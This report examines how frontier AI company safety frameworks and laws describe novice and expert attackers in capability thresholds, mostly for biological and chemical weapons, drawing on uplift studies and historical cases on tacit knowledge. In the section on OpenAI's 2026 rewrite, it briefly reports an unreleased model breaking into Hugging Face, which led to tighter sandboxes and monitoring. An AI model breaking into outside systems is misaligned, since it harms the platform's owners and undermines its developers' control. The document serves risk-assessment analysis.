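# Defining Novice and Expert Threat Actors in AI Capability Thresholds

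## Why do AI danger thresholds name a type of attacker?

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models, set these thresholds in public safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen other companies have followed. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds protections before releasing it or, in the gravest cases, stops developing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), this if-then structure suits dangers that have not yet appeared, because it keeps a company from paying for safeguards too early or adding them too late. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

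Companies could instead base their thresholds on compute or risk. A compute threshold counts the processing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Capability is a better guide to danger than compute and easier to assess than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives this compromise as the reason capability thresholds became the usual choice for biological risk.

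Many of these thresholds specify a type of attacker as well as what the model can do. In May 2025 the Forum compared its members' biological thresholds and found that, with slight variations, they depend on whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. An actor tier is the class of possible attacker that a threshold describes. A novice, in this usage, has no specialist training in the field relevant to the weapon, though companies differ on how much general training a novice may have. An expert has advanced training or proven skill in that field. Some thresholds name a well-resourced team instead of an individual.

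### Helping whom, to do what, compared with what?

Suppose a trained cook and someone who has never made a sauce both use the same recipe assistant. Its step-by-step instructions for a white sauce allow the beginner to make one, but add nothing to what the cook already knows. Then it suggests, in two lines of kitchen shorthand, an unusual way to stabilise a mousse. The cook can try it, but the beginner cannot tell whether the idea is sensible or what to do when the mixture splits. A general rating of the assistant would not show which of them it helps in either case. And if the beginner already owned a good cookbook, even the white sauce instructions may have added very little.

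The phrase "dangerous capability" is incomplete until someone specifies the person, the task and the comparison. Uplift is the improvement in what an actor can do with an AI model, compared with a stated baseline without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of novices attempting a simulated sequence of steps with and without a model. The uplift is the difference in their success rates.

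The size of that difference depends on who the participants are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence. If that is right, uplift could be small for someone who cannot use the answers, larger for someone who can, and different in kind for someone who already knew most of them, rather than simply shrinking as skill grows.

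A model's test score can't show how much the model would help a particular type of attacker. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. The score is good evidence that the model can supply answers many specialists lack, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could act on those answers or whether a virologist who can ask colleagues would need them.

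How much a model helps depends on the task as much as on the person using it. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 participants in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. They also describe a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The studies differ in design, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. Still, a model could help novices with computer-based tasks without helping them in the laboratory.

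Finally, uplift depends on the baseline, meaning the tools that an actor is assumed to have without the model. In trials that Anthropic describes in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The trials measured uplift over the internet, so the same plans might have shown no uplift if the control group had used a rival model of equal ability.

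Some companies therefore fix the baseline to a year. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023 for its expert-team threshold. Others, including Amazon and Microsoft, compare with whatever is available now. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both approaches. A moving baseline permits what it calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds a little risk and no single model crosses the threshold. Using a fixed baseline captures the accumulated change, but the baseline may become unrealistic over time.

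OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines the person, the task and a comparison with existing tools in a single test. OpenAI tracks a category of harm only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that it could not already be achieved with existing tools at that scale, by that threat actor or for that cost. An outcome that a state laboratory could have achieved in 2021 can still count as new if a model lets one graduate working alone achieve it.

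A threat model puts these pieces together. It is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what broad route, with what means and how likely success is. Analysts may start from a catastrophe and ask how AI could contribute to it, or start from an ability and ask how someone might misuse it; the Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the arithmetic for each route to harm:

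expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm a successful attempt causes. AI's contribution is this figure with AI minus the figure without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases the figure without AI on attackers who make little or no use of it.

The choice of actor affects every term. OpenAI links its novice threshold to more likely and more frequent attacks with known agents, so that threshold mainly concerns *N* and *P*. It links its expert threshold to a new kind of threat that could kill millions, which concerns *h*. A company that named no actor would have trouble explaining which of these risks it was guarding against.

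### What goes into an actor tier

"Novice" and "expert" sound like measures of skill, but the descriptions behind them usually contain more. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies as of April 2026. One of them, from the AI company Magic, concerns cyberattacks and features a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. That is a level of schooling, a length of time and a budget in one phrase. Across such texts, six attributes recur:

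- Formal education is the schooling a person has completed, for which a credential such as a degree serves as evidence.
- Hands-on skill is the ability to carry out the work in practice, including tacit skill, which people gain by doing or watching and can hardly pass on in writing.
- Money is what the actor can spend on materials, services or other people's labour.
- Equipment is the tools, workspace and materials that the actor already controls or can get access to.
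- Time is how long the actor can keep at the project, including preparation and failed attempts.
- Team size is the number of people who work together, which determines how far they can divide the labour.

Education and hands-on skill are easy to confuse, and people disagree about how much a degree reveals about practical ability. Money and infrastructure also overlap, since money can buy equipment. Zhang separates them because infrastructure is what an actor has now, while money determines what the actor could still acquire. A student with no money may still have access to a university laboratory.

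Zhang also uses six attributes, but merges education and practical skill into "prior domain knowledge" and adds skill with AI itself, on a scale from typing prompts to altering a model's internal parameters. The addition makes sense for models that anyone can download, because a person who can modify such a model can also remove its safeguards.

An actor profile is a description that states each attribute separately, whichever attributes are on the list. Zhang divides five of the attributes into five levels and one into four, which allows 12,500 different profiles. A policy that uses only the words "novice" and "expert" allows two. The difference gives some idea of how much a label leaves readers to fill in, though no policy needs 12,500 thresholds. Zhang found that the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological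 and nuclear weapons.

### Capability and intent

All six attributes concern what an actor could do. Zhang's matrix deliberately omits motive and covers the capacities that would help someone cause harm with AI, regardless of identity or affiliation. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, list intent among the factors that affect the risk, along with expertise and access to laboratories.

Most tiers assume intent. They are defined by what would happen if a person with a certain background tried to build a weapon. This is a reasonable way to test a model, since a developer can measure how much its product adds to someone's abilities but has no comparable test for how many people plan to build one. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know things about threat actors' plans and intentions that companies don't.

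The assumption causes problems when the question is about risk rather than ability. Very few trained biologists want to hurt anyone, so the number of people with biology degrees is a bad estimate of *N*. Treating qualifications as reassurance is no safer. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Their training showed that they were capable, but not what they intended. Some policies instead use a word such as "terrorists", which conveys a motive but not the level of skill, money or organisation.

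### Why most definitions come from chemical and biological risk

Anthropic observed in 2025 that every frontier AI company's safety framework mentioned biological risk. It gives two reasons for its own concern. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike attacks with more local effects. Material obstacles have also been shrinking as laboratory supplies become cheaper and more standard, so more of the remaining difficulty lies in acquiring knowledge and know-how, which an AI model might make easier.

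The obstacles to a biological attack also vary enormously from person to person, which seems the better explanation for why biological thresholds in particular name an actor. A model can explain, plan and troubleshoot, but in the usual scenario a person still has to do the physical work. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one, and worries about both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors. In 2025, however, the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus among companies only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled actors.

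Some companies define their cyber thresholds by a type of hacker, but OpenAI mostly defines its own by tasks, such as automating an entire attack against a reasonably well-defended target. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the higher of its two cyber thresholds because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The skill of the person who starts an attack matters much less once a model does the work itself. OpenAI's higher biological threshold can also be met by a model that could complete the whole process through connected equipment with no human intervention. Defining thresholds by type of attacker suits a period, or a kind of task, in which people remain a bottleneck.

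Chemical weapons usually share a threshold with biological ones. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and treats their results as indicators for both. Less public detail is available on nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI keeps them in a separate research category and cites the difficulty of handling classified information.

The vocabulary of novices and experts developed largely around one family of threats, and it uses one or two words to describe education, skill, money, equipment, time and team size. These six attributes would have to rise together closely enough to form a single scale. A lone postdoctoral researcher with no budget makes that doubtful, because they rank high on education and skill but low on money and team size. Risk analysts face a further problem when they turn a phrase like "well-resourced" into assumptions about how many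 such actors exist, how long they persist and how often they succeed. Because the phrase contains no numbers, two analysts can read it differently, and the same model may cross the threshold on one reading and fall short on the other.

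## What do company policies and laws say a novice or an expert is?

Company definitions are short. OpenAI describes a novice in seven words in a table cell, and Anthropic puts most of its description of an expert team in footnotes. Lawmakers have written even less. California's frontier AI law refers to expert-level help without describing who might receive it.

### A basic technical background

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in April 2025, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

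Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has a comparable lower threshold, called CB-1. It covers models that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them.

The two phrases cover different people. OpenAI requires a relevant background and mentions no qualification, while Anthropic gives a STEM degree as an example without requiring it to be relevant. A civil engineer who last studied biology at school fits Anthropic's example, but that training has little to do with pathogens. A hospital technician with no degree and ten years at a laboratory bench clearly has a relevant background, possibly more than a basic one. She doesn't match Anthropic's example, although the "e.g." means the description could still include her. A biology graduate fits both descriptions.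 Neither company's novice is a complete beginner, because both descriptions require some technical background.

Neither company sets an upper limit on how much a novice can know. Read literally, OpenAI's phrase includes a professor of microbiology, since a professor also has a basic relevant background. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend this, because it has a separate threshold for experts, but it doesn't say when someone stops being a novice, so it's unclear whether a second-year doctoral student counts as one.

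The tasks also differ, since OpenAI's novice has to create a threat, while Anthropic's has to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A model that helped graduates with production but not release could reach OpenAI's High threshold and still fall short of Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI's framework as a whole addresses harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" but gives no number.

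CB-1 does not state a baseline, so an assessor has to choose one. The 2023 comparison applies only to Anthropic's higher threshold. CB-1 also sets no maximum team size, since it covers "individuals or groups". The closest thing to a limit is in Anthropic's recommended safeguards for this level, which concern individual users and "relatively small teams".

In their thresholds, Google DeepMind has described actors by their resources and Meta by their skill, rather than by schooling. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, set one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, based on whether a model gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 paired actors of low and moderate skill with known weapons of medium impact in its lower tier, and highly skilled actors with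 more destructive weapons. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

These approaches can classify the same person very differently. A retired virologist living on a pension has few resources, so Google DeepMind's threshold covers her. Meta would put her in its upper tier, and she has much more training than the undergraduate degree that Anthropic gives as an example. A rich property developer who never studied science has more resources than Google DeepMind's threshold covers. Meta would put him in its lower tier, and he lacks the background that OpenAI and Anthropic both require.

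### Experts, and teams that need one

A model reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to those in the most dangerous class listed by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI doesn't define "expert", so the person could be a virologist, a chemist or a specialist in computational design, with or without a doctorate, and one year or thirty years into a career. This threshold has no 2021 baseline of its own, although OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it decides which categories of harm to track.

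In Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, the expert is a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would normally need to recruit to develop a new weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in place of that specialist and carry the project from design to deployment.

In Anthropic's examples, the team might have "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes, and there might be hundreds of specialists of the kind it lacks. "Normally" means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic says it has in mind the sorts of teams that real attackers could realistically have.

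A person with a recent PhD could therefore count as the expert in OpenAI's threshold but only as a supporting team member in Anthropic's. The two companies' reports on "expert" thresholds may describe help for people at quite different levels.

Anthropic's examples are more informative than OpenAI's single word, but they are still imprecise. "Millions" could mean two million dollars or several hundred million. The people with PhDs could be virologists or physicists, and they could work on the project full time or answer an occasional question. The number of specialists affects how demanding the threshold is, because a model must be more capable to replace one of the best 300 people in a field than to replace one of the best 5,000.

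In CB-2, Anthropic also describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons of this kind. If the hardest part is instead getting equipment or making a design work in practice, a model might supply everything the missing specialist knew and the team might still fail. Such a model would meet the first half of Anthropic's definition, which is about replacing expertise, but not the second half, which requires the team to be able to develop the weapon.

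OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds both pair novices with known weapons and experts with novel ones. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could open unprecedented ones.

Neither company's thresholds clearly cover a skilled team that uses a model to make a known weapon. The team has more than a basic background, so it fits the lower threshold poorly, and the weapon isn't new, so the higher threshold doesn't apply. A model that helped such a team a great deal would often help biology graduates too, and would reach the lower threshold that way. But this isn't guaranteed, because advice can be useful to specialists and too terse for anyone else to follow.

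Getting past a model's safeguards takes another kind of skill. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends protections that would make even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers unlikely to "reliably jailbreak models" (trick them into ignoring their restrictions) or to steal and modify them. People who are good at jailbreaking may know no biology, and Anthropic's description of the team includes no skill with AI or computer security. A company could therefore judge correctly that a model helps a team of biologists and still misjudge whether that team could get past its safeguards.

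### Did OpenAI change its definitions in 2026?

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company had concluded that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early evidence suggested Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

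The main worry in both developments was what models might do by themselves inside OpenAI's own research systems. Neither was about a novice or an expert getting help with a weapon. The changes described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reflect that worry. They include tighter sandboxes (closed environments for running models), stricter limits on network access and more monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI halts the process that set it off. eWeek reports no change to the definition of any attacker.

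OpenAI also kept using the old structure. When it placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, covers containing models during research, monitoring them when staff use them and preventing misuse after release. The rewrite could still introduce new definitions, but the latest public wording of "novice" and "expert" appears to be that of April 2025.

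OpenAI repeated that wording in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tier 2 uses the novice wording of the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, and Tier 3 uses the expert wording of its Critical threshold. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

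In the governance framework, Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts. Minor help for an expert therefore belongs in Tier 1, while help with a novel weapon belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI doesn't mention major help for an expert with a known weapon, so that gap remains.

OpenAI's High cyber threshold applies to models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, whoever is using them. Tier 2 of its newer governance framework has nearly the same test but specifies "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI doesn't explain how small. Naming small organizations could matter, because a model might remove a bottleneck for a criminal group of ten people but add little for an intelligence agency that had already solved the problem.

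The documents also consider different amounts of harm for the same novice. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework, in line with California's law, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A graduate working alone might be able to carry out the smaller attack but have no chance of carrying out the larger one, so whether a model enables that graduate can depend on which document the assessor uses.

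### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The phrase most naturally means assistance as good as an expert would give, regardless of the recipient's own expertise.

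The recipient still matters, but only indirectly. Under the act, the risk has to be that the model will materially contribute to deaths, injuries or damage above a certain level, and advice that nobody could act on would not contribute to them, however good it was. A regulator would therefore still have to ask who might realistically use the model, and the act doesn't describe that person.

California's SB 53 has something like a baseline. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. OpenAI's date of 2021 has much the same effect, since it comes before capable chatbots. But SB 53 sets no date, so anything people publish on the open web next year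 will count as available.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed referred to the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but did not describe an attacker or the quality of the help an AI model gave. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act's definition of catastrophic risk close to California's, but the act still has no novice tier.

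The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a third approach. Companies can sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The risks it covers include a model significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors who want to develop, acquire or use these weapons, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. "Malicious" describes only a motive. A barrier could be a lack of knowledge, money, equipment, time or colleagues, so the phrase could cover all six attributes of an actor without specifying any of them.

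The EU code's wording resembles that of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order included models that could substantially lower the barrier to such weapons for "non-experts", but didn't define the word. "Non-expert" is broader than "novice" as OpenAI and Anthropic use it, because it includes both complete beginners and people with doctorates in unrelated subjects. The EU code isn't limited to non-experts, so it also covers a model that removes an obstacle for a trained virologist.

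California and the EU both leave it to companies to define the attacker. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU code requires companies that sign it to set measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do. For example, OpenAI's governance framework repeats the EU's phrase about barriers to entry almost word for word in its list of risks, but its tiers use OpenAI's own definition of a novice. California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, so a company's informal phrase can have legal consequences.

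Anthropic hasn't asked lawmakers to adopt its own tiers. Its June 2026 legislative proposals (Anthropic, 2026) recommend a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. The proposed obligations would apply to developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These criteria don't refer to undergraduates, PhDs or well-resourced teams. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as the cost of training dangerous models falls. One likely attraction of the financial criteria is that officials can check them in a company's accounts, while they have no similar way to check whether an attacker's background is "basic".

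### The person helped and the quality of the help

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 define the person a model might help, while California's law defines the quality of the help. The same model can therefore qualify under one approach but not the other.

Suppose a model answers difficult laboratory questions as well as a leading virologist, but in language that only another virologist can follow. It provides expert-level assistance but may not help a novice at all. Now suppose another model offers no more information than a good undergraduate textbook, but patiently guides a beginner by detecting misunderstandings, breaking each task into small steps and keeping the beginner from giving up. If that were enough for a graduate to make a known weapon, the model would reach OpenAI's High threshold, even though an ordinary teaching assistant could have given any one of its answers.

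They also require different evidence. A developer can test whether help is expert-level by giving a model and a group of specialists the same questions and comparing the answers. The virology test on which a model outscored specialists in their own areas is fairly direct evidence of this kind. Testing whether a model enables a novice means finding people with the right background and seeing what they can do. That is slower and more expensive, and it depends on a description of the novice detailed enough to recruit from.

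Some thresholds combine the two. CB-2 describes both the team that receives the help and the specialist the model has to replace. OpenAI's governance framework describes Tier 2 in terms of the novice, but gives examples based on quality, such as information similar to "direct interactions with subject matter experts". The comparison also changes, because the description refers to the tools of 2021 while the examples refer to what a "non-specialist" would find difficult to obtain from the open internet or manuals.

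OpenAI's threshold for AI research is unusually clear about who receives help and how much. A model reaches High in that category if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI can be this specific because the researchers are its own employees, whereas potential attackers are not a known group.

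### Which attributes the texts leave blank

The table compares these texts on the six attributes of an actor and on the baseline. "Blank" means the threshold or legal definition contains nothing on that point.

| Text | Formal education | Hands-on skill | Money | Equipment | Time | Team size | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Basic relevant background, no degree named | Blank, unless "background" includes it | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Tools of 2021 |
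| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Blank | "Expert", undefined | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| OpenAI, governance framework, Tier 2 (cyber) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | "Small organizations" | Blank |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Undergraduate STEM degree, as an example | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Individuals or groups of any size | Blank |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Recent PhDs from top programmes, as an example | Blank | Millions of dollars, as an example | Blank | Blank | A team of unstated size | Best AI models of 2023, as an example |
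| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Blank | Blank | Low to medium resources, no sum | Blank, unless "resources" includes it | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Meta, February 2025 | Blank | Low, moderate or high, undefined | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Existing tools, no date |
| California, SB 53 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Public information from sources other than foundation models |
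| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Close to California's |
| EU Code of Practice | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Blank | "Non-experts", undefined | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

The time column is empty. A model might enable a biology graduate who can keep trying for three years but be useless to one who gives up after a month, and none of these texts specifies which graduate to consider. A company can specify time and money in half a sentence, as Magic's policy on cyberattacks does by giving its undergraduate a deadline and a budget.

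Equipment is almost as neglected. OpenAI discusses it for nuclear weapons, citing fissile material, specialised equipment and the other resources required as serious physical barriers. But it treats equipment as an obstacle to building the weapon and doesn't describe an attacker who might already have some. Its biological thresholds don't specify whether the novice is working in a kitchen or has access to a university laboratory.

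Hands-on skill appears only in labels such as "expert", "non-expert" and "moderate skill", which don't specify what the person has done before or how anyone could check. The most concrete entries in the table are degrees, probably because a degree is easy to name and a recruiter can verify it. Anthropic's two thresholds therefore rely on education, even though the work they describe is largely practical.

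The blanks are harder to excuse in the company rows than in the rows for California and New York. Most of the blanks in the state rows arise because those laws define the help, and a law of that kind can work without a full description of the recipient. The company thresholds, however, depend on what a particular person could do. If the definition of a novice doesn't specify a budget, an assessor can assume any budget, including an ordinary salary or nothing at all, and still be consistent with the text.

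Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Anthropic says that, at this stage of AI development, it can't specify in advance and in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, which leaves room for better methods, though it acknowledges that people may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic's explanation is a fair reason not to fix the tests in advance, but a weaker reason to leave out the attacker's time and equipment, since a company could state those as assumptions today and revise them whenever it revised the policy.

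## How much does a degree say about hands-on skill?

A degree certifies that someone has passed a university's courses, and a doctorate certifies that they have also completed original research. Anthropic uses both as examples of qualifications an attacker might have. But much of the work its thresholds describe happens in a laboratory or workshop, so these labels are useful only if schooling predicts practical ability.

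### What a credential leaves open

Someone with a science degree can probably read a technical paper and recognise the basic concepts of a field. Someone with a doctorate has also stuck with a difficult problem for several years. These are advantages for an attacker, but a degree is weak evidence about a person's exact field, how recently they practised it, how much of their training was in the lab, and whether they can carry out techniques similar to the ones they know.

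People with the same degree can have very different hands-on experience. One person with a doctorate in biology may have spent four years growing cells, while another spent four years writing software. A degree also doesn't show whether someone's skills are current. Anthropic mentions "recent" PhDs in its example of an expert team, but its undergraduate example doesn't specify when the person graduated, so it includes someone who graduated in 1985 and went into banking.

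In the 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine giving written instructions for a delicate experiment to someone with wide book knowledge of science. They predict that this person will fail at first and learn slowly, if at all. They add that some procedures are so specific that even an experienced laboratory scientist needs either in-person teaching or a long period of trial and error.

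Skill in one technique therefore doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, reaches a similar conclusion about biology. According to George Mason University's summary of her research (2024), even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of biological agents doesn't easily translate into weapons expertise.

People with the same credential also differ in practical knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the 80th-percentile PhD expert scored 63% on a multiple-choice test about practical problems in biological work, while the consensus score for experts was 80%.

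Governments that want nuclear weapons seem to think their scientists need practical training as well as a degree. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that in almost every successful programme, the state sent some of its scientists to train in foreign laboratories and then brought them home. In the 1950s, South Africa had scientists who understood the theory behind a nuclear programme but didn't know how to build or run one. Five heads of its laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Governments would hardly send scientists abroad for training if a physics degree were enough, though the scientists presumably brought home documents and contacts as well as skills.

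Missing know-how can delay a project without stopping it. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers had plenty of instructions and all the materials they needed to make centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves because of a small habit of the technicians who assembled the parts. An experienced colleague might have corrected the habit on the first day. The Iranians found the problem themselves, but they lost some machines and probably a few weeks.

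### Three physicists with no weapons experience

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began testing what physicists could do without weapons experience. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for the next country to get the bomb. Managers chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden, another young PhD, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It lasted until 1967 and took about three person-years, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the declassified papers.

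The managers took unusual care to keep experienced colleagues from accidentally teaching the three physicists anything. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect real understanding to be much harder to transfer.

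The physicists believed their design would work without a test. Frank told them afterwards that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, saw no evidence in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the design was either a success or a flop. Censors had removed most of the report, including its main conclusions. In the surviving fragments of an internal critique, the reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected result seemed unwarranted.

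The papers that the Archive posted in 2025 make success look more likely. In an announcement from the time, the State Department called the design workable, and Frank told officials in his briefing that the experiment had succeeded. The technical grounds for that verdict are still secret, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's conclusion.

Even a complete success would have been only on paper, because the physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, workshops and factories. An appendix to the report estimated that facilities to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. Wellerstein also doubts that three new physicists had the right mix of skills between them. He thinks that three more senior physicists, with relevant experience and some knowledge of engineering and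 chemistry, could have achieved a different result.

Academic training may even have slowed them down. They chose the harder of two designs partly because they found it more interesting. Two internal critics said this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results.

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had physics PhDs but were new to the task. They resemble the recent PhDs in Anthropic's example of an expert team, but they also had the "basic relevant technical background" in OpenAI's definition of a novice. When asked whether any three physics PhDs could have completed the exercise, Frank suggested not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. If he was right, a physics PhD alone doesn't show that someone could have completed it.

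### Knowing more than one can tell

The Livermore managers feared accidentally passing on what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) reports his slogan as "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Most cyclists can't explain how they balance, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

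In the academic article that Carrigan quotes, MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into explicit form "and perhaps cannot". Much of the later dispute comes from this ambiguity about whether the knowledge can be written down. If it can, a patient author or an AI model could still do so.

The sociologist Harry Collins watched physicists struggle with a gap of this kind, which he describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). A Russian team had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being set vibrating. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the measurement and failed. In 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He returned in the summer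 of 1999, and after another week together they got the result. A Glasgow physicist who had been there later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present.

These were research groups at leading universities, so better credentials would not have helped them. They apparently benefited from spending time beside someone who could already do the work. Collins attributes only some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. One setback occurred because the Russian visitor had overstated the quality of a crystal he left behind.

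In his later book, Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three types:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the learner needs to hear.
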